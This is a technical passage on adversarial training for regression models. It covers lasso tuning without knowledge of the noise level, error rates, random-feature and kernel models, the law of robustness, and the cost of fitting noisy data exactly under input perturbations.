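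w · (δ‖β‖/w^(1/k))² = δ²‖β‖² · w^(1 − 2/k)

to the average squared error. If k is below 2, the exponent is negative and the error grows without limit as w shrinks.

Like adversarial training, every member of the family has an interpolation threshold, up to which an exact fit is optimal, and another threshold above which all coefficients are zero. The interpolation threshold is the same for every k above 2 but usually higher for the square-root lasso (k = 2). When the model fits all outcomes exactly, the k = 2 adversary gains the same however it divides its budget among the observations, so it can shift the budget to any the model begins to miss without losing anything. Missing an outcome is therefore penalized more heavily, and the exact fit stays optimal up to a larger δ.

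Stefansson and colleagues compute the solution by extending the reweighted ridge method that already worked for adversarial training, so that each round also updates how the budget is divided. In their tests, the extended method was faster than a general solver for large samples, especially at k = 2 and k = ∞.

### Setting the strength without knowing the noise

The lasso has to shrink enough to avoid fitting noise, and how much that is depends on the noise level. Suppose y = Xβ₀ + ε on the training data, and let

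g = max |(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼεᵢ|, with the maximum over the features j.

This is the largest accidental association between a feature and the noise. Let D be the average squared difference between the fitted and the true predictions on the training inputs:

D = (1/n) ‖X(β̂ − β₀)‖₂²

Since the lasso solution β̂ is at least as good as β₀ on the lasso objective, multiplying out the squares gives

D ≤ (2/n) εᵀX(β̂ − β₀) + λ(‖β₀‖₁ − ‖β̂‖₁).

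By Hölder's inequality, the first term is at most 2g(‖β̂‖₁ + ‖β₀‖₁). If λ is at least 2g, the terms in ‖β̂‖₁ add up to zero or less, and what remains is

D ≤ 2λ‖β₀‖₁.

Ribeiro and colleagues quote a version with λ above 3g and a constant of 8 instead of 2. In both versions the analyst wants the smallest λ that satisfies the condition. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and no entry of X exceeds M in absolute value, g is at most about Mσ√(2 log m / n). The right λ is therefore proportional to σ, which the analyst usually does not know.

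For ℓ∞ adversarial training, they prove that if δ exceeds 3g divided by the mean absolute noise, then

D ≤ 8δ‖β₀‖₁ · (mean of |εᵢ| + 10δ‖β₀‖₁).

Doubling the noise doubles both g and the mean absolute noise, so the condition on δ stays the same. A budget proportional to M√(log m / n) is enough for any σ. Statisticians call such a method pivotal. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang introduced the square-root lasso in 2011 to obtain this property.

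The table of equivalent lasso penalties shows why the square-root lasso and adversarial training can be tuned without knowing the noise level σ. Their equivalent λ is roughly 2δ√T, and the root mean squared residual √T rises with the noise, so λ does too. The squared ℓ1 penalty is equivalent to λ = 2δ²‖β̂‖₁, which does not contain the residuals, so an analyst who uses it to control noise must know both σ and the size of the true coefficients. Tuning without σ therefore depends on the cross term, which the lower bound leaves out.

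Stefansson and colleagues extend the result to all orders k from 2 to ∞, with better constants. Let N be the q-th root of the average of |εᵢ|^q, where 1/k + 1/q = 1. For adversarial training, N is the mean absolute noise, and for the square-root lasso it is the root mean squared noise. If δ exceeds 2g/N, then for an ℓ∞ attack

D ≤ 6δN‖β₀‖₁ + 2δ²‖β₀‖₁².

These conditions are sufficient but often far too strict. Suppose there are n = 1,000 observations of m = 10,000 independent features that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. If 16 features have a coefficient of 0.25 and the rest have zero, the signal has variance 1, and we assume the noise does too. The first theorem would then require a δ of about 0.48, and the second about 0.32. But adversarial training sets every coefficient to zero once δ reaches about 0.29, so either choice gives a model that ignores its inputs. The theorems still hold,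 because that model's error is 1 and their bounds on D are much larger. They show how δ should change with n and m, but the constant factor has to be found by experiment.

### How fast the error falls

With δ proportional to √(log m / n), the bound on D falls like 1/√n as the sample grows, so halving it takes four times as many observations. This rate, known as the slow rate, needs no assumption about how the features relate to each other. Ribeiro and colleagues note that one cannot improve the bound for the lasso without such an assumption.

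A faster rate of 1/n is possible if only s of the true coefficients are nonzero and the features are not too strongly related. The second requirement is the restricted eigenvalue condition. Take any s features and any vector v whose entries on the other features have an ℓ1 norm of at most three times that of its entries on the chosen ones. The condition says that

‖Xv‖₂/√n ≥ φ‖v‖₂

for some φ > 0 that is the same for all such vectors and all sample sizes. It rules out combinations that put most of their weight on a few features and yet nearly cancel in the data.

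The argument is easiest for the lasso. Let h = β̂ − β₀, and let a be the ℓ1 norm of h on the s relevant features and b its ℓ1 norm on the others. On the irrelevant features the true coefficients are zero, so ‖β₀‖₁ − ‖β̂‖₁ is at most a − b. If λ is at least 4g, the earlier inequality becomes

D ≤ (λ/2)(a + b) + λ(a − b) = (3/2)λa − (1/2)λb.

D is not negative, so b is at most 3a and the condition applies to h. It gives ‖h‖₂ ≤ √D/φ. Since a is at most √s‖h‖₂, we obtain

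D ≤ (3/2)λ√s · √D/φ, and therefore D ≤ (9/4)sλ²/φ².

The error is now proportional to λ² instead of λ, which turns 1/√n into 1/n.

Stefansson and colleagues prove the same kind of result, with δ² in place of λ², for the whole Wasserstein family under ℓ∞ attacks. They credit Belloni and colleagues with the earlier result for the square-root lasso, and Xie and Huo (2024) with the one for adversarial training. Because δ contains √(log m), where m is the number of features, the error falls like (log m)/n, or like 1/n if m is fixed.

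Their simulations used noise with standard deviation 0.5, orders k of 2, 3, 6 and ∞, and ten runs per setting. The error fell like 1/n with ten independent features, five of them relevant, and like 1/√n with two features whose correlation violates the condition, and the order made little difference.

The penalty itself causes the slow rate in the second simulation. Ordinary least squares has an average D of σ²m/n as long as no feature is redundant, even if the features are strongly correlated. With only two features, an analyst who cares only about D would do better without a penalty. The bounds are useful when m is large compared with n, because least squares would then fit the noise.

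### From prediction error to attacks

All of these theorems bound the error on the unperturbed training inputs. They do not directly bound the error on new inputs or under perturbation. Bounding the error under perturbation also requires a bound on the ℓ1 norm of the fitted parameters, which the proofs provide.

It is simplest to derive for the square-root lasso. At the true coefficients, the training error is the mean squared noise. Call its root N, as before. The root of the training error is convex in β, so it lies above its tangent at β₀:

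√T ≥ N − (g/N)(‖β̂‖₁ + ‖β₀‖₁)

If δ is at least 2g/N, the factor g/N is at most δ/2. The solution also satisfies √T + δ‖β̂‖₁ ≤ N + δ‖β₀‖₁, because it minimises the objective. Combining the two gives

‖β̂‖₁ ≤ 3‖β₀‖₁.

Stefansson and colleagues obtain a factor of 3 + δ‖β₀‖₁/N for the whole family. Ribeiro and colleagues obtain a factor of 8 for adversarial training, under a stricter condition on δ. Neither factor depends on the number of features, unlike the ridge norm in the experiment above.

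Now suppose the training inputs occur again with new noise of variance σ², and an ℓ∞ adversary with budget δ_test attacks them. The risk without an attack is σ² + D, so the upper bound gives, for the square-root lasso,

√(adversarial risk) ≤ √(σ² + D) + 3δ_test‖β₀‖₁.

The adversary can move predictions at most three times as far as it could under the true coefficients. More data makes D small, but the second term does not shrink while δ_test is fixed. Extending the bound to new inputs would require replacing σ² + D with the standard risk, which takes further assumptions about the feature distribution.

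Unlike a budget chosen for robustness, the recommended δ is meant to guard against chance correlation between the features and the noise. This correlation shrinks as the sample grows, so δ falls like 1/√n. With enough data, the fitted coefficients therefore approach the true ones, at least when the features are not redundant. The true coefficients are generally not the most robust choice when outcomes are noisy, so an analyst who expects attacks of a fixed size needs a training budget that does not shrink to zero as n grows.

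### Predicting a wheat trait from genes

Ribeiro and colleagues tested adversarial training as protection against noise on the same 504 wheat lines used to test the reweighted ridge solver. The full dataset records whether each line differs from a reference at about 1.1 million positions in the genome. Because neighbouring positions tend to agree, the researchers started from a version that omits many near-duplicates. They drew subsets of m positions from this version to predict one continuous trait.

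One experiment compared the lasso, ridge regression and adversarial training, each at the best strength found by grid search, with the minimum ℓ1-norm and ℓ2-norm interpolators. It measured error on test lines without an attack. At m = 1,000, the lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training had clearly lower error than the minimum ℓ1-norm interpolator. As m grew, the three methods' errors became similar, so careful tuning mattered less. For large m, the minimum ℓ1-norm interpolator also had lower error than the minimum ℓ2-norm one.

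A second comparison tested whether the theorem can replace the grid search. The noise ε is unknown, but its scale cancels in the condition on δ, so the analyst can draw a vector ξ of random normal numbers with any variance and use

δ = 0.5 · ‖Xᵀξ‖∞/‖ξ‖₁.

This improves on the formula with √(log m / n) because it uses the actual inputs. If many positions carry nearly the same information, their largest association with random noise is smaller than it would be for independent features, so δ is smaller too.

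With this δ, adversarial training and the lasso had comparable test errors when the lasso's penalty was chosen by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on four fifths of the training data and tests it on the remaining fifth. The simulated rule needs only one fit, but it still needed some tuning, because the theorem's factor of 3 proved too conservative and the paper chose 0.5 by experiment. A similar rule for the square-root lasso divides by ‖ξ‖₂ and uses a factor of 0.1, also found by experiment. Results for one trait in one crop don't show that these factors would work on other data.

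## Random features and kernels

In the cases so far, the adversary shifts the features that the regression multiplies by its coefficients. Many models first transform the inputs and then fit a regression to the result. Such a model is linear in its coefficients but may not be linear in the inputs, which the adversary can change.

### A linear map before the regression

Suppose a fixed matrix S turns d inputs x into m features Sx. The prediction is then

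(Sx)ᵀβ = xᵀ(Sᵀβ),

which is an ordinary linear model in x with coefficients Sᵀβ. The exact formula still holds, with the norm of Sᵀβ in place of the norm of β:

worst squared error = (|e| + δ‖Sᵀβ‖)²

The two norms can differ greatly. If S copies a single input 100 times and every copy has a coefficient of 0.01, the ℓ2 norm of β is 0.1, but Sᵀβ is 1 because a shift of the input changes all the copies at once. If instead half the coefficients are 1 and the other half are −1, the ℓ2 norm of β is 10, but Sᵀβ is 0, so the attack has no effect.

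With a random S, the analyst can vary the number of coefficients without changing what the adversary can attack. In ordinary linear regression, every new coefficient requires a new input. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore extend their adversarial training results to a model by Bach in which x stays fixed and the analyst observes a growing number of random projections of it.

### A nonlinear map

Now let the features be φ(x) for some nonlinear φ, so that the model predicts f(x) = φ(x)ᵀβ. Its Lipschitz constant, Lip, is the smallest number for which

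|f(x + Δx) − f(x)| ≤ Lip · ‖Δx‖

for all inputs and shifts. For a linear model this is the dual norm of the coefficients. No shift within the budget can change a prediction by more than δ·Lip, so the upper bound keeps its form:

adversarial risk ≤ (√R + δ·Lip)²

The lower bound, R + δ²‖β‖² in the linear case, has no such counterpart. Ribeiro and Schön's proof constructs a single shift that changes every prediction by the full limit, and this step fails for nonlinear models. A nonlinear model may be steep only where few inputs lie, or its slope may level off before the perturbation reaches its maximum allowed size.

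For example, f(x) = 0.1·sin(100x) has a Lipschitz constant of 10. If the residual is 1 and δ = 1, the upper bound on the squared error is 121. But all predictions lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so an attack can change them by at most 0.2. The squared error therefore cannot exceed 1.44. Replacing ‖β‖ with Lip in the linear lower bound would give 101, which is above this maximum.

The bound can also be loose when perturbations only move the prediction toward the outcome. The function f(x) = |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. At x = 0 with outcome 1, the prediction is too low, and any shift of up to δ = 0.5 raises it. The adversary therefore does best to leave the input unchanged, and the squared error stays at 1, while the bound is 2.25. A small Lipschitz constant is thus sufficient but not necessary to ensure that attacks do little harm.

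### Random features under adversarial training

A random-features model predicts

f(x) = Σⱼ βⱼ s(wⱼᵀx)

where s is a nonlinear function and the m directions wⱼ are random vectors of length 1. The analyst fits only the coefficients β. This is a neural network with two layers, the first of which stays random.

A common choice for s is the ReLU function, max(t, 0), which makes each feature either zero or equal to wⱼᵀx. As long as no feature switches between the two, the model is linear in x, and the exact formula applies with the directions of the nonzero features as the rows of S. A larger shift switches some features and changes the slope.

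*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) calculates the adversarial risk of this model after ℓ2 adversarial training. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the outcome is a weighted sum of them plus normal noise, with a true coefficient vector of length 1. In the limit where the numbers of inputs, features and observations grow in fixed proportions, the worst shift has a closed form, and the model behaves like a linear regression on normal features with the same covariance. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 matched the theory closely.

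With three observations per input, the effect of adding features depends on the attack:

- With almost no attack, the risk shows double descent and is lowest with unlimited features.
- Under weak attacks, with δ up to 0.5 for noiseless outcomes or 0.05 for a noise variance of 0.5, the risk is lowest at some finite m above n. Beyond that point, more features raise it.
- Under strong attacks, with δ of 1 or more, the risk starts at that of predicting zero, rises to a peak beyond m = n and then falls, but never below its starting value.

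More data can make small models preferable. For δ = 0.1 and one of the noise levels, the risk rose with m/n over the whole plotted range when there were 100 or 1,000 observations per input. The "curse of overparametrization" is that extra features can increase the risk under attack even when they reduce it without one, and even though training accounts for the attack.

The strength of the adversary only partly explains the failure under strong attacks. Without noise, scaling the true coefficients by one half gives a predictor with an adversarial risk of 0.90 at δ = 1, compared with 1.00 for predicting zero. A random-features model with enough features can closely approximate this predictor, but adversarial training on three observations per input does not produce a model with a risk that low.

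### Smooth interpolation needs many parameters

A well-known theorem seems to favour large models. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke prove that a model with few parameters can fit noisy data closely only if its Lipschitz constant is large. If m is the number of parameters and the training error is below the noise variance by an amount a, then, apart from constants and logarithms,

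Lip ≥ a√(nd/m).

The theorem assumes that outcomes and predictions lie between −1 and 1, and that small changes in the parameters change the predictions only slightly. It also needs a property of the inputs called isoperimetry, which *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) states as follows, for some constant c and every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant Lip:

probability that |f(x) − E f(x)| ≥ t is at most 2exp(−dt²/(2c·Lip²)).

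In many dimensions, a function with a limited slope is therefore nearly constant on most inputs. Normally distributed vectors satisfy isoperimetry with c = 1 when scaled to a typical length of about 1. The 2022 paper also proves versions of the law without this assumption.

A function must correlate with the noise to bring the training error below the noise variance. A single function, chosen before seeing the data, is nearly constant on the inputs, so the probability that it correlates strongly enough is at most about exp(−a²nd/(10⁴c·Lip²)). The proof compares this probability with the number of meaningfully different functions that a model with m parameters can represent, which is roughly exp(m) if we ignore a logarithm in the exponent. For one of them to fit the noise, m must be at least of order a²nd/Lip², and solving for Lip gives the law.

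For inputs of length about 1, the Lipschitz constant must be of order √d when there are as many parameters as observations, and keeping it bounded takes about nd parameters. For standard normal inputs, whose length is about √d, the required constant is √d times smaller, or √(n/m). The Euclidean norm of the minimum-norm interpolator falls at the same rate when features are isotropic.

The theorem's constants are so small that it reveals little about a particular model. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the original bound with a factor of 1/512. For a million observations, a million parameters, 1,000 inputs, a = 0.5, c = 1 and a logarithmic factor of 10, the bound guarantees only that the Lipschitz constant is at least 0.01. It therefore doesn't require a shift as long as a typical input to change the prediction by more than 0.01.

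Bubeck and Sellke's theorem is compatible with the curse of overparametrisation. It gives a necessary condition for fitting noisy data smoothly, but it doesn't imply that a model with enough parameters will be smooth, or that fitting the noise is a good idea. On the second point, Hassani and Javanmard note that a small model that doesn't fit the training data exactly can also have a small Lipschitz constant. They also measure adversarial risk directly, and a large Lipschitz constant does not determine that risk.

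### Attacking the features instead of the input

Adversarial training of a nonlinear model is difficult because the worst input shift usually has no closed form. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by letting the adversary shift the features φ(x), in which the model is linear.

Their method uses a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel equals the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′), where φ may have infinitely many entries, so a computer can work with k without ever calculating φ. The fitted function has the form f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢk(x, xᵢ), and its squared norm is

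‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ).

For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖₂²/(2h²)) with width h, functions that vary quickly have a large norm ‖f‖. Kernel ridge regression minimises the training error plus λ‖f‖².

If the adversary may add any v with ‖v‖ ≤ δ to the features, the exact formula applies again. The analyst minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ max (yᵢ − ⟨f, φ(xᵢ) + v⟩)² = (1/n) Σᵢ (|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + δ‖f‖)²

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. The algorithm is a kernel version of the repeated ridge regressions used for linear adversarial training. It starts with all weights wᵢ equal to 1 and λ = δ, then alternates between two steps:

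1. Fit a kernel ridge regression with weights wᵢ on the squared residuals and penalty λ.
2. With eᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ), set wᵢ = 1 + δ‖f‖/|eᵢ| and λ = δ² + δ · (mean of |eᵢ|)/‖f‖.

Each fit takes on the order of n³ operations, and the method usually needs only a few rounds.

As in linear adversarial training, the penalty λ rises with the residuals and so adapts to the noise. It also falls if fitting the data requires a function with a large norm. In kernel ridge regression, the analyst has to make both adjustments.

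Ribeiro and colleagues compare adversarial training with kernel ridge regression by bounding the average squared difference between f and the true function at the training inputs. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and B the norm of the true function. If k(x, x) = 1, as for the Gaussian kernel, and δ is proportional to 1/√n, the bound for adversarial training is of order σB/√n. Kernel ridge regression has a bound of the same order if λ is proportional to σ/(B√n), but σ and B are usually unknown. If λ is instead proportional to 1/√n, its bound is of order (σ² + B²)/√n, which is about 100 times σB/√n when σ is 1% of B.

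The proof for adversarial training has a gap, because it uses an upper bound on the average residual where it needs a lower bound. If the noise is normal and δ is slightly above 2.5/√n, the argument used to bound the Wasserstein family's error gives the same leading term with different constants.

### Protection against changes to the input

An input shift Δx moves the features by ‖φ(x + Δx) − φ(x)‖. If this distance is at most δ for every shift the adversary can make, an adversary who can move the features directly by up to δ can raise the error at least as much as one who changes the input. The training objective is then an upper bound on the training error under input attacks. The bound is usually not exact, because most feature shifts correspond to no possible input.

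For the Gaussian kernel, the squared feature distance is 2 − 2exp(−‖Δx‖₂²/(2h²)), so the guarantee covers shifts with

‖Δx‖₂ ≤ h√(2 log(2/(2 − δ²))), or about δh for small δ.

Ribeiro and colleagues print δ instead of δ² here, which overstates the protected distance by a factor of about three at δ = 0.1 and ten at δ = 0.01. The same correction applies to the exponential kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖₂/h). Its protected distance is only about δ²h/2 because the kernel has a sharp peak, so tiny input shifts change the features noticeably.

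Under the Gaussian kernel, the feature distance is at most ‖Δx‖₂/h, so the Lipschitz constant of f is at most ‖f‖/h. Penalising ‖f‖ therefore limits how much any later input attack can change the prediction. As in the linear case, however, a budget δ of order 1/√n becomes too small for attacks of a fixed size as the sample grows, and Ribeiro and colleagues recommend a fixed δ for such attacks.

The method also works with several kernels at once. The objective then contains δ times the sum of the norms of the component functions, which acts like a lasso penalty on whole kernels. The guarantee covers input shifts that are small as measured by every kernel's distance.

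### Results on real and simulated data

With the default δ, adversarial training did about as well as cross-validated kernel ridge regression on several benchmarks without attacks, but it adapted less well than ridge regression to rough functions. With the Matérn-5/2 kernel, the test error for a smooth sine wave fell like n^(−1.08) under both methods. For a square wave, it fell like n^(−0.37) under adversarial training and n^(−0.63) under cross-validated ridge regression.

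The next table gives R² for predicting the age of abalone from eight measurements, with and without attacks on the test inputs.

| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack, δ = 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature attacks, default δ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature attacks, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature attacks, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
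| ℓ2 input attacks | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| ℓ∞ input attacks | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Training against feature attacks with the default δ did not reduce accuracy here and made the model much more robust than ridge regression. The larger fixed budget gave the best result under the strongest attack but reduced R² on unaltered data by a third. On US crime data, the default method and ridge regression both scored 0.65 without an attack. Under the ℓ∞ attack with δ = 0.1, the default method scored 0.44 and ridge regression scored 0.21. On pollution data from only 60 locations, the differences were small compared with the uncertainty.

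The comparison with training on input attacks is less conclusive. A constant prediction equal to the mean scores about zero under any attack, so a model trained against the ℓ∞ attack should not score −0.11 under it. The optimiser may have stopped far from the minimum after 300 passes over the data. The paper also gives two values for the training budget, 0.05 in the text and 0.1 in the table. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that training on feature attacks did better because they are easier to optimise against, which fits these numbers.

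### The cost of an exact fit for any method

The harm that Peng and Yang found in fitting noise exactly does not depend on the choice of features or kernel. Their result assumes that the true function belongs to a Hölder class, a set of functions with a given degree of smoothness s. For s ≤ 1, the function must be bounded and satisfy

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L‖x − z‖₂ˢ

for a constant L. A larger s places similar limits on its derivatives. The d inputs are spread fairly evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, and the risk is the squared distance from the true function's value, so it leaves out the noise in new outcomes.

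For the hardest function in the class, the lowest possible risk has the following order.

| | No attack | Attack with budget δ |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | n^(−2s/(2s+d)) | n^(−2s/(2s+d)) + δ^(2·min(1, s)) |
| Exact fits only | n^(−2s/(2s+d)) | the same two terms + a noise term |

The noise term is the average, over new cases, of the largest squared noise among the training points within the adversary's reach. There are on the order of nδᵈ such points. While nδᵈ is small, the noise term is proportional to it. Once nδᵈ reaches a constant, the risk no longer tends to zero, and when nδᵈ is well above log n, the noise term grows like log(nδᵈ).

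For example, with 10,000 observations of two evenly spread inputs, s = 1 and an ℓ∞ attack with δ = 0.01, four training points on average lie within δ of a new case, and 98% of cases have at least one. The noise term is then at least 0.98σ², while the other two terms are of order 0.01 and 0.0001.

A margin of error equal to a sufficiently large multiple of √(log n) removes this damage, and Peng and Yang show that a margin of this order is nearly necessary unless the attack is extremely small. Adding parameters doesn't help either. With d fixed, neighbouring training inputs are about n^(−1/d) apart, but their noise differs by about σ, so the slope of an exact fit must grow like σn^(1/d). This is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's law, which gives only a lower bound on the slope.

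In simulations with one input and 80 observations of the function x³ − x, a non-interpolating local polynomial regression had a median risk of 0.07 without an attack and 0.16 under an attack with δ = 0.05. The median risk of an interpolating version rose from 0.09 to 0.83. For another function and δ = 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 lowered the risk of the non-interpolating regression from 0.19 to 0.12 but raised that of the interpolating version from 1.23 to 2.25.

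Peng and Yang also trained a neural network to predict the fuel consumption of 392 cars from weight and horsepower. As training increased from 30 to 1,000 passes over the data, the network's ordinary test error rose by 14%, while its error under an attack with δ = 0.1 more than doubled. With seven predictors, the error under attack rose less.

Peng and Yang conclude that no change of architecture can make a neural network optimally robust if it fits noisy data almost exactly. How much this explains in practice depends on the number of input variables, d. With n observations, the risk stops converging at a perturbation budget of order n^(−1/d). For a million observations, this is 0.001 when d = 2 but 0.87 when d = 100, where an adversary would have to move an input across most of the cube to reach a training point. For images with thousands of pixels, this mechanism can explain the effect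 of barely visible changes only if the data lie close to a surface of much lower dimension.
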